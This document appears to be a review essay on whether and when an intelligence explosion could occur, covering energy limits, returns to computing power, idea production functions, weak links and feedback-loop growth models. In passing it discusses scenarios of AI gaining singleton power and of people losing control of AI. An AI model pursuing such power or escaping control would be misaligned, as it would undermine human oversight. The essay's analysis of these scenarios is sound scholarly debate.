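Another of Murphy's arguments suggests that the boom in Hanson's economy would end even sooner. If half of an economy depends on physical resources whose supply has stopped growing, their share falls to 5% once the whole economy has grown tenfold, and to 0.5% once it has grown a hundredfold. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free, although everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy thinks this is impossible, because one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. Hanson's economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which would cut the physical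 share to about a hundredth of 1%. If Murphy is right, either its energy use would have to grow far faster than 2.3% a year or its boom would end within months.

Faster growth in energy use brings the limits closer:

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until use is ten times today's | Years until the surface reaches boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 100 | 420 |
| 10% | 24 | 100 |
| 30% | 9 | 37 |
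| 100% | 3 | 14 |

The first column of dates is more relevant, because Murphy's figures imply that waste heat at ten times today's energy use would roughly match the current heat imbalance behind climate change. But nothing in the table slows growth at the start. Davidson counts 30% annual growth in world output as explosive, and energy use growing that fast would take about nine years to increase tenfold. A finite ceiling limits the size of an explosion much more than its speed. Energy also constrains output more tightly than it constrains intelligence, since a better algorithm can do more with the same electricity, and a human brain needs only about 20 watts.

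Developers may run short of money before they run short of energy. For decades, they could buy far more computing power each year without spending proportionally more. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) warn in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that if chips stop improving, ten times the computing power will cost ten times as much.

### Whether intelligence keeps up with hardware

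Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that ten times the computing power seems to make a machine much less than ten times as intelligent, which would make that cost matter more. His main evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who collected decades of records on how much computing power various systems used and how well they performed. Ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. In weather prediction, it cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In predicting how proteins fold, it added 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy, though that figure rests on only five of about 200 papers, because the rest didn't give enough information.

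Weather forecasts have improved slowly despite much faster growth in computing power. The American weather service's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, while the average error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, and he asks anyone who believes this to explain what they mean by "intelligent". He also cites research on scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These too show less than proportional returns.

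If the pattern holds for intelligence in general, an explosion would be much harder to achieve. Suppose a machine gains one point of intelligence for every tenfold increase in computing power. It would need ten billion times as much computing power to go from 10 points to 20, and a hundred billion billion times as much as that to go from 20 to 40.

But these scores are not measures of intelligence, and some could not have improved exponentially for long, because forecast error cannot fall below zero and protein accuracy cannot exceed 100. Elo has no upper limit, but its scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the odds by about four. Chess programs' computing power grew about 100 million times between 1957 and 2019, which at that rate multiplied their odds against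 a fixed opponent by about 70,000. The same data thus show linear growth in Elo and exponential growth in the odds of winning. On both scales, performance grew less than proportionally with computing power, so Thorstad's point still holds in a weaker form.

He expects the objection that such scores measure intelligence poorly, and asks his opponents for a plausible metric that does grow exponentially. He had not seen one. The odds of winning at chess would qualify, but they measure only a narrow skill.

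Better software also complicates the comparison. Thompson and colleagues mention research suggesting that a modern chess algorithm on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue reached that level with far more computing power. But they estimate that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance. Hardware and software improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An explosion driven by better algorithms might not need the enormous increases in hardware that Thorstad envisions.

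The AI results of 2025 and 2026 bear mostly on this part of Thorstad's case. In a footnote, he suggests defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, perhaps tested on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles. By 2026 the best systems solved nearly all the puzzles in its first version. That is real progress on a measure he proposed, but a score capped at 100% cannot show whether intelligence is growing linearly or exponentially. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, is closer to what he asked for because it has no ceiling. It has grown roughly exponentially, but developers were also using exponentially more computing power, so this growth does not show that AI was driving its own improvement. Evidence that machines are approaching human ability does not count against Thorstad, because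 he grants that they may.

### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad applies these doubts to the two best-known philosophical defences of an explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Turing with an average person, which Thorstad calls the observational argument. This argument relies on a single, favourable moment, when there were still easy discoveries to make in computing. Thorstad accepts that returns were high then.

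Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with skill at design. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, so the example does not show one designer producing a better one. These objections remove most of Chalmers's support for the thesis, but they do not show that it is false.

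Bostrom gave more reasons to expect an explosion, and Thorstad finds several believable but too weak. Engineers could well make brain emulations more efficient, train systems on more text, and buy better hardware, but he sees no argument that the gains would be large and lasting enough. He notes that humanity already has everything in the Library of Congress and is not superintelligent. Another of Bostrom's reasons is that a single software insight might be all that is missing, but Thorstad thinks this merely restates the hope of an explosion.

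Thorstad's most important objection is to Bostrom's account of past progress. Bostrom supposed that capability had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling as capability rose. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant, since research on chips rose 18-fold, and that intelligence did not double whenever hardware did. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

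The 18-fold figure does not support this conclusion by itself. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, not per doubling. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three million-fold. The last doubling took 18 times the effort of the first but added about 1.5 million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell roughly 80,000-fold. If capability tracked transistors, and AI supplied effort in proportion to its capability, the exponent p in the idea production function would be about 1.8, still well above the threshold for a finite-time singularity.

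Thorstad therefore has to rely on his other answer. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then 18 times the effort produces the same gain as before, so recalcitrance has risen 18-fold. His reply to Bostrom thus depends on how intelligence relates to hardware, and the choice of scale matters most for that relationship.

### What he leaves to economists

Thorstad adds that slow progress would make a singleton harder to argue for, because people and rival projects would have time to react.

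In another footnote he distinguishes the singularity he doubts, a technological one in the intelligence of machines, from weaker claims about an economic singularity of the kind Nordhaus discusses. He calls those claims highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Output could grow explosively without superintelligence, so his doubts about whether a chess rating measures intelligence would not count against them. His arguments about bottlenecks, scarce energy and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would still apply, and economists already have ways to put all three into a growth model.

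## The view that economists should model it even as speculation

Naudé shares many of Thorstad's doubts but wants economists to study an intelligence explosion anyway. He lists well-known sceptics, including the linguist Noam Chomsky and the physicist David Deutsch, but assumes that a singularity is "at least hypothetically possible". He published the paper in 2022, and he and two co-editors included it in a Cambridge University Press volume in 2024.

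### Why he wants economists involved

One of his reasons is that economists have neglected the subject. Trammell and Korinek had found that economists writing about AI mostly studied jobs and paid little direct attention to a new growth regime or a catastrophe. Nordhaus complained that macroeconomists wrote a lot about robots and almost nothing about a singularity. Joshua Gans, who has modelled how people might lose control of an AI, called the ideas behind that fear "profoundly economic".

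Neglect alone is a weak reason to model an intelligence explosion, since economists also neglect subjects on which they have nothing useful to say. It matters only if economists learn more from the first few papers on a new subject than from the thousandth on an old one. The advantage of being early has shrunk since 2022, because more economists now model an explosion.

Naudé's other reason is that people will debate the subject with or without economists. Physicists already discuss the limits to growth, and philosophers discuss what people owe to future generations. Many of these philosophers accept longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions matter most. Naudé thinks longtermists misuse expected values, and that economists would do better because they are used to weighing small changes in costs and benefits. He says the fear that robots would cause mass unemployment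 came mostly from computer scientists, engineers and philosophers, and faded somewhat as economists worked on it. He suggests that fears of a singularity may fade in the same way. They may, but an economist who expects to calm people down has a motive to stop testing parameter values once one gives a reassuring result.

### Krugman's interstellar merchant

Naudé says he took inspiration from *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman, 2010), which Krugman wrote in 1978. In it, Krugman asks how a merchant should calculate interest on a cargo that travels at close to the speed of light. There are two possible answers because less time passes on the ship than on the planets.

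Suppose the ship travels at 80% of the speed of light, and the round trip takes 20 years by the planets' clocks and 12 years by the ship's. At 5% interest, the voyage must return 2.65 times its cost if the merchant counts 20 years, but only 1.80 times if the merchant counts 12. The merchant should count 20, because a bond bought at home instead would have earned interest for 20 years whatever the ship's clock showed. Krugman also proves that competition will equalize interest rates on the two planets.

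"The Theory of Interstellar Trade" shows that economic reasoning can settle a question about a situation nobody has ever encountered. But it relies on special relativity, which physicists have tested thoroughly, and on opportunity cost, which applies to any investor. No theory of machine intelligence is nearly as well established. Krugman also wrote the paper as a joke, describing his theorems as "useless but true" and thanking a committee to re-elect William Proxmire, a senator famous for mocking wasteful research grants. In 2013, he wrote that the field had an extensive literature "consisting of one paper", his own. Nobody was going to base policy on it, whereas Naudé wants economists to influence how much society spends on averting a catastrophe.

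### Whether AI is stuck in small worlds

Naudé is calm about present-day AI because of an argument from decision theory. Economists usually model a rational person as someone who maximizes expected utility. For each action, this person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. AI developers do something similar. An image classifier learns by minimizing its expected error, which is mathematically the same as maximizing a utility, and other programs learn by maximizing a reward.

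The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its modern form in 1954, thought it suited only what he called small worlds. He explained the idea with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" is good advice in a small world, such as a simple card game, where you can work out beforehand everything that might happen. "Cross that bridge when you come to it" suits a large world, where you can't. For example, someone starting a company in a new industry can't list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability.

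Naudé argues that because AI systems maximize expected utility, which works only in small worlds, they can operate only in small worlds. He concludes that they pose little threat of a "hard take-off", a jump to superintelligence within weeks or less. He also cites an experiment by Kuriksha, who trained simulated agents to decide how much to save. Agents that had learned to save well while poor saved badly once they were rich, and vice versa.

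The conclusion doesn't follow, because Savage's restriction concerns where the theory gives good advice, and a machine can still act where its method gives bad advice. Kuriksha's agents, for example, kept saving after their wealth changed, but they saved badly. Such errors are a reason to distrust an AI outside its small world, and they hardly make us safe from it.

The argument also conflates the goal of training with the abilities it produces. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, which is a very narrow goal. But people write about nearly everything, so a model that predicts text well picks up abilities that are useful for much more than prediction.

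Even if AI could work only in small worlds, an intelligence explosion might start in one. Much AI research has a clear score, such as how fast a program runs or how large a prediction error remains after a fixed amount of computing. A system could become very good at improving those scores and still be very bad at running a company. If people still had to choose which scores were worth improving, they would be a bottleneck, so the best version of the small-worlds argument is a special case of Thorstad's. The small-worlds argument is more persuasive against a singleton, because holding power over a world full of rivals is about as far from a small-world task as possible.

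### What has changed since 2022

Naudé described the AI of 2022, such as chatbots and search engines, as narrow, "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence and unable to recursively improve itself. One author he cites listed abilities that deep learning still needed, including exploring the world, writing its own code and retaining memories. When Naudé began writing the paper, he asked GPT-3, then one of the most advanced language models, how AI could improve economic theory. He called its short paragraph about finding patterns in data excellent but limited to narrow AI.

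The claim about code is out of date. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The claim about self-improvement is partly out of date. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". Both companies were measuring their own products, but AI now does a substantial part of the work of building AI, which it did not do when Naudé was writing.

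Other assumptions have held up better. He worried that deep learning was brittle, so that small changes in a situation could make it fail, and nobody has shown that this problem is solved. He also reported other people's forecasts of an AI designed to improve itself around 2050 and human-level AI around 2061, but warned readers not to put much faith in them. On balance, the changes weaken his reassurance and strengthen his case for modelling an explosion, since he recommended the work even when he thought the danger remote.

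### Why high stakes are not enough

Recommending work on a remote possibility again raises the problem of Pascal's mugging. In Naudé's version, an unarmed mugger promises to come back with a million dollars if Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds $10. Naudé puts the chance that the mugger keeps his word at 0.0001% and values the offer at $100, but at that chance it is worth only $1, so Pascal should keep his wallet. The chance would have to be 0.01% for the offer to be worth $100.

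The slip doesn't protect Pascal for long, because the mugger can promise a hundred million dollars instead. As long as the mugger can raise the prize faster than Pascal's trust in him falls, he can justify any demand. Naudé finds the same pattern in a calculation by Bostrom, in which cutting the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives.

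Economists have faced a similar problem since 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli analysed a game in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The casino pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite, but nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli argued that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the winnings, the game is worth $4.

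That isn't quite enough to stop the mugger, who can promise a number with millions more digits. So Naudé says one must either cap utility or ignore very small probabilities. But ignoring them can be a mistake, because a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each day adds up to nearly 4% over a century. He also wants economists to discount the future. At 3% a year, $7 trillion in a thousand years is worth about a dollar today, which defeats most arguments about the distant future. But $7 trillion in 30 years is still worth nearly $3 trillion today, so discounting does little to reduce the importance of an explosion that might come within a few decades.

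A mugger's logic is also no help in choosing what to study, because it supports work on an intelligence explosion, hostile aliens and every other scenario with large enough stakes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have shown that judging each catastrophe separately can lead to bad policy. For example, if averting each of ten catastrophes would cost 12% of national income, each might look worth averting, but no country could pay for all ten.

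These objections apply when an author thinks the chance of an intelligence explosion is minuscule, or has no idea what it is, and justifies modeling it by the size of the stakes. They don't apply to people who put the chance at 5% or 10%, because those people are guarding against a realistic risk, like someone buying fire insurance.

### A better test

A model is useful only if some result it might produce would lead someone to act differently. Economists call this the value of information, and it suggests a rough formula:

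value of the work = p × S × d − c

Here p is the probability of the scenario. S is how much better things would go, in that scenario, if people made the right decision instead of the wrong one. The term d is the chance that the model changes the decision from wrong to right, minus the chance that it changes it from right to wrong. The term c is what is given up to build the model, including whatever else the researchers could have done with their time.

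Suppose an economist gives an explosion a 2% chance. If a good decision would save $1 trillion and her model has one chance in 100,000 of bringing it about, the work is worth $200,000 before costs, which might pay for a year of her time. If the model has only one chance in a million, the work is worth $20,000 and she should do something else. If the chance of an explosion is as low as the mugger's 0.0001% and the model's chance is one in 100,000, the work is worth $10. Raising the savings to $100 trillion, roughly a year of the whole world's output, only brings that to $1,000.

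The formula is open to the mugger's trick unless its users estimate p from evidence independent of the stakes and put some limit on S. The numbers will be rough in any case, and d is the hardest to estimate. The formula also leaves out what people can learn from a model about the tools it uses. For Krugman's model d was zero, but its merchant is still a good way to explain opportunity cost.

Requiring that a model could change a decision rules out many models. Naudé and Dimitri at least name such decisions in *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, where they use a model of a race between AI developers to recommend government purchasing and taxes on AI. A growth model that shows which measurements would give early warning of an explosion could also change what governments monitor.

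Another model in Naudé's paper does worse. It concerns the "dark forest", an idea from a novel by Liu Cixin in which civilizations hide from one another for fear of attack. Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal, and an alien civilization, probably a superintelligent AI, can reply, stay silent or strike. Earth scores −1 if the aliens strike and zero otherwise, even if they send a friendly reply. The advice to stay silent therefore follows from the assumption that Earth has nothing to gain from contact. Anyone who followed it would be acting on the modeller's assumption, which is how d can turn out to be negative.

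### The charge of distraction

Before discussing aliens, Naudé warns that what follows may be "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible". The phrase comes from Floridi's *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, which applies it to talk of a singularity in general. Floridi, a philosopher, describes AI as successful agency without intelligence. He thinks it is changing the world, but that people should be designing the information societies they want to live in rather than worrying about science fiction. His earlier essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* used the example of Tay, a stupid Microsoft chatbot that was dangerous because it absorbed whatever people fed it. Users taught it to post racist abuse within 16 hours.

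Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, makes a related case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarizes an earlier version, in which Mueller finds three fallacies in the fear that AGI could wipe out humanity. The first is believing that a machine can have general intelligence at all, the second is attributing human motives such as self-preservation to machines, and the third concerns how much power superior calculation would bring.

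The first two doubts weaken the case for an explosion less than the case for extinction. An explosion requires machines that are good at AI research, but they need not be good at everything or want anything for themselves. The doubt about power is more serious for the singleton claim, which depends on a lead in intelligence turning into control.

Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* adds that AGI is too poorly defined to be a useful research goal. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. That preference is about what to build, so someone could share it and still want economists to study what happens if a company builds AGI anyway.

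Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other worries. According to the University of Zurich, people stayed aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This is some evidence against the charge of distraction as a claim about public opinion. It doesn't settle the matter for research, because an economist who spends a year on a singularity can't spend the same year on unemployment. That loss belongs in c, though in 2022 it was probably small, since nearly everyone in the field was already working on jobs.

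Floridi also calls the singularity a rich-world preoccupation, in a passage that Naudé quotes with some sympathy. A 1995 growth model by Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon offers a more charitable explanation. They asked whether a society should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might wipe everyone out, and found that giving up growth to avoid the risk was optimal only for affluent societies, which have more to lose and less to gain. On this account, reasonable rich people would be expected to worry about extinction, though poorer people might just as reasonably want the money spent on something else.

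### What would change their minds

The Next Web (2016) reported that Floridi had dismissed fears of superintelligence because computers kept failing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His example was one silly answer from a 2014 contest. Chatbots are no longer so easy to tell from people. No amount of good conversation could refute his later view, that AI has agency but no intelligence, but that view doesn't rule out an explosion either. If agents without intelligence began to produce better agents, with nobody choosing the problems for them, Floridi could keep his definition and would still have good reason to drop the charge of distraction. Mueller would have reason to reconsider if skill in one field reliably carried over to others, and if superior calculation had begun to give its owners power that their rivals could not match.

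It is harder to say what would change Naudé's mind, because he asks only that a singularity be hypothetically possible, and no experiment could show that it isn't. If he used the formula, evidence could count against his view. If AI kept taking over more of AI research and progress still failed to speed up, p would fall. If economists kept publishing models for another ten years and no government, company or investor acted differently because of them, d would be close to zero, however large the stakes.

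## The view that growth models can state when an explosion happens

Some economists write equations for how research improves technology and work out which parameter values would make progress accelerate into an intelligence explosion. They leave the actual values to be measured.

Most of the recent models assume that AI can already do research as well as a person, and they track how cheaply it does so rather than how intelligent it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from Forethought, calls the result "a labour explosion", because the number of researchers grows while their ability stays the same. These models therefore do not answer Yudkowsky's question about smarter designers. The essay treats them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research time to become more intelligent.

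### The condition on the return to research

The usual starting point is an idea production function that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Here A is the level of technology and E is research effort, meaning the number of researchers at work:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

The constant c scales the growth rate. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and it is usually below one because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so the growth rate of A keeps falling.

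To keep technology growing at a constant rate, research effort has to grow. If effort grows by 1% a year, technology can grow by λ/β % a year. That ratio is the return to research, r. A 1% rise in cumulative research effort also eventually raises technology by r%.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and let A be the efficiency of its algorithms. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. With C for the quantity of chips, research effort is

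E = C × A

Putting this into the first equation and holding C fixed gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates with no new chips and no people. If λ is smaller than β, every improvement lowers it. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1. In terms of the simpler equation with a single exponent p, p equals 1 + λ − β and also has its threshold at one. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for that exponent, so its r and the return to research are different numbers.)

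Suppose λ is one, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. After each doubling, the AI supplies twice as much effort. If r is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.7 times as much work as the last, so it takes 35% longer. If r is 1.3, the next doubling needs 1.7 times as much work, so it takes 15% less time.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
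|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Fifth doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 174 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All ten together | 53 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |

With r = 1.3, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 6.8 years. With r = 0.7 there is no explosion, but automation still makes progress much faster. The AI takes 14.5 years to make the tenth doubling, whereas the research staff who made the first doubling in a year would need more than 7,000 years.

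Predicting when an explosion would happen requires an estimate of λ as well as r. For a given r, λ affects how fast progress accelerates but not whether it does. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.3, each doubling takes only 8% less time than the last, and the model reaches infinity in 13 years instead of just under seven.

### Essential tasks that only people can do

The derivation assumes that AI does everything research requires. Aghion and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, making goods or ideas requires many tasks, some of which only people can do. Their main theme is the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which the activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of an economy's spending as everything else gets cheaper. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

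The simplest case is the earlier example of a research process with two equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With H for human work and M for AI work, the formula is

research output = 2 / (1/H + 1/M)

When M and H both equal one, research output is one. As M grows, 1/M shrinks towards zero but 1/H stays at one, so even unlimited AI labour only doubles output.

The ceiling depends on the elasticity and on how much weight human work has in the process:

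| Elasticity of substitution | Human work has half the weight | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.8 is below one, so human work still limits research, but a sixteenfold speedup would satisfy many people who expect an explosion.

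The ceilings in the table are also too low if people can change jobs. In the task model that Trammell and Korinek work through, when machines take over half the tasks, the people displaced can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machines, output can then reach four times what people alone could produce. The ceiling rises to 100 times if machines take over 90% of the tasks, and to 10,000 times at 99%. Adding machines to tasks they already do soon stops helping, but the ceiling keeps rising as they take over more tasks. These figures assume that someone who used to write code can do whatever work still needs a person, which may not be true in a research laboratory.

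The same arithmetic shows how automation could have gone on for two centuries without an explosion. With the same elasticity and plentiful machines, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year raises output per person by about 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. If the share of remaining tasks automated each year stays constant, growth stays steady even if automation continues forever.

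Aghion and colleagues find that growth can explode if AI takes over all the tasks in making both goods and ideas. With an elasticity of exactly one, even partial automation can be enough, because of a loop that runs through the whole economy. Better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more machines, and the machines raise output further and help with research. Trammell and Korinek write the condition for an explosion in this case as

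ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and ξ is the corresponding percentage for research. Suppose ξ is 0.5 and β is 1. If α is a third, close to capital's present share of income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to 1.5% more capital, which boosts research by 0.75%. This is too little to offset the 1% by which ideas have become harder to find. If automation in factories and offices raises α to 0.6, the same improvement leads to 2.5% more capital and a 1.25% boost to research, so growth explodes even though machines play no larger part in research than before.

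### Weak links and the record of past automation

Charles Jones has since become the best-known advocate of the view that such bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links", will make any explosion slow. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. But growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, and he expects weak links to delay any acceleration until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner while delaying the benefits, because someone who wants to do harm only has to break one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could still help a criminal hack the financial system.

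Jones and Christopher Tonetti illustrated the point in a February talk, which Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If its supply became infinite overnight, the country would be only about 2% richer, because everything else would be as scarce as before. That figure is correct if the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods is 0.5. If it is 0.8, the gain would be about 8%.

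However, the example assumes that software keeps performing the same tasks. An AI that only did more of what today's software does would be a disappointment, but people who expect an explosion have in mind software that takes over tasks it has never done before.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) suggests that this distinction matters a great deal. The paper studies the American economy since 1950 and several industries since the 1980s, allowing both people and machines to improve at different rates in different tasks. It finds that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers doing the same kind of task.

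A firm that replaces a worker with a machine as soon as their costs are equal gains nothing at first, but it gains over time because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If the machine improves three percentage points faster each year, then after 20 years it does about 80% more than the worker would have done for the same money. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private business productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

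They then project growth with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links.

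The historical half of this work is more reliable than the forecast, but its measure of automation is uncertain. Nobody keeps a record of which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic". They also label the whole paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) says Jones has given strong reasons to expect AI to have only modest effects on growth for at least that long. Others think the same work shows how much the results depend on the inputs. In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who had heard Jones speak notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation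 will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wide gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that weak links exist, but they disagree about how long the links will last. Past data are a poor guide to that, because until recently no machine could do most of the thinking that goes into research. Future cases could be faster than the computer industry, which is the fastest on record.

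### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek's review sorts the possible futures by which part of the economy machines take over. If they take over production, output in the simplest case is

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. A is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is one and the economy puts all its output into new machines, their number doubles every year, with no new ideas at all. If technology then improves so that each machine builds two more, the number triples the next year. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of machines, so labour's share falls towards zero, though wages could move either way.

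This result holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about natural resources. Land, energy and minerals receive less than 5% of income today. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and population is constant. With capital's share of income at a third, output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines take over all the work and resources keep a 5% share, output grows by 20% a year. The resource constraint stops growth from accelerating forever, but the world economy would still double about every four years. If resources became a tight bottleneck, growth would eventually slow, as in Murphy's calculations about energy. Trammell and Korinek expect a long period of acceleration first, since human energy use is less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

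Automating research alone has less certain effects. People still make the goods, so an explosion can come only from technology, and whether one happens depends on r. If r is below one, long-run growth still requires a growing population, but the same population growth produces faster technological growth. With r = 0.7 and a population that grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.7% a year when people do the research and by about 2.3% a year when machines do it.

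Before settling at that rate, the economy would boom. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months, and the United States could buy many more, since it spends less than 2% of its output on information-processing equipment. The boom would eventually end if nothing else changed, but during it the virtual researchers could work out how to automate production. In that case, the long-run limits on research alone might never matter.

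The review also gives reasons why r might change once machines did the research. A university that doubles its budget gets twice as many separate brains, which communicate slowly, while a developer with twice the budget can build one larger system, which might use the money better. Developers can also copy their best system, whereas a country that expands its research workforce has to hire less gifted people. Both differences would make r higher than the history of human research suggests.

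Other considerations weigh against an explosion. Some research may have to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. In that case, extra researchers can push the growth rate toward a fixed maximum but not past it. The need for profit may also limit growth. A firm pays for an invention because it expects to stay ahead of its competitors for a while, and if improvements came ever faster, no lead would last long enough to repay the cost.

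AI may also need information that only a working economy can supply. Language models learned from decades of human writing on the internet, and further progress may require records of what people learn on the job. If so, a million AIs as capable as Einstein would run out of data to learn from, and research could grow only about as fast as the economy that supplies the data.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data are a by-product of economic activity. If machines eventually take over every task in this model, they always do so slowly, because the share of tasks left to people falls only as a power of time. For example, it might take ten years to fall to a tenth and another ninety to fall to a hundredth. Growth still explodes once capital can accumulate. Slow progress with the last few tasks is therefore a weaker argument against an explosion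 than it appears, at least if firms can keep adding machines.

### When progress in one field feeds another

The single condition on r treats AI research as a closed loop, but better algorithms also help engineers design chips, better chips run more copies of the algorithms, and both raise the income that pays for further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects as a network of research sectors in which progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive.

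Some growth models include two feedback loops. The technological loop runs directly from one research sector to another. The economic loop runs through output, because a richer economy can finance more research. In these models, growth explodes if the combined strength of the two loops exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can do so together. Suppose AI does all software research, with r = 0.7. A 1% rise in AI's research effort eventually improves software by 0.7%, which adds 0.7% to the effort. Because that is less than the initial 1%, this loop alone would die out. Now suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, so 1% more AI effort means 0.05% more chip research. Trammell and Korinek put r for chips at about five, so chips become 0.25% better. The two loops together add 0.95% to the effort, which is still too little.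 If the growing economy also buys 0.1% more chips, the total reaches 1.05% and the process accelerates. This total works like k in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

Davidson and colleagues set the parameters of a simple simulation to match recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. That figure rests on several assumptions:

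- AI has already taken over software research completely. The model does not predict when, or whether, that will happen.
- Ideas get harder to find at a rate that researchers can estimate from the past.
- Discoveries in one sector really do make research in the others more productive.
- Higher output pays for more research.
- The recent trends in AI progress are a fair guide to how the automated process would behave.

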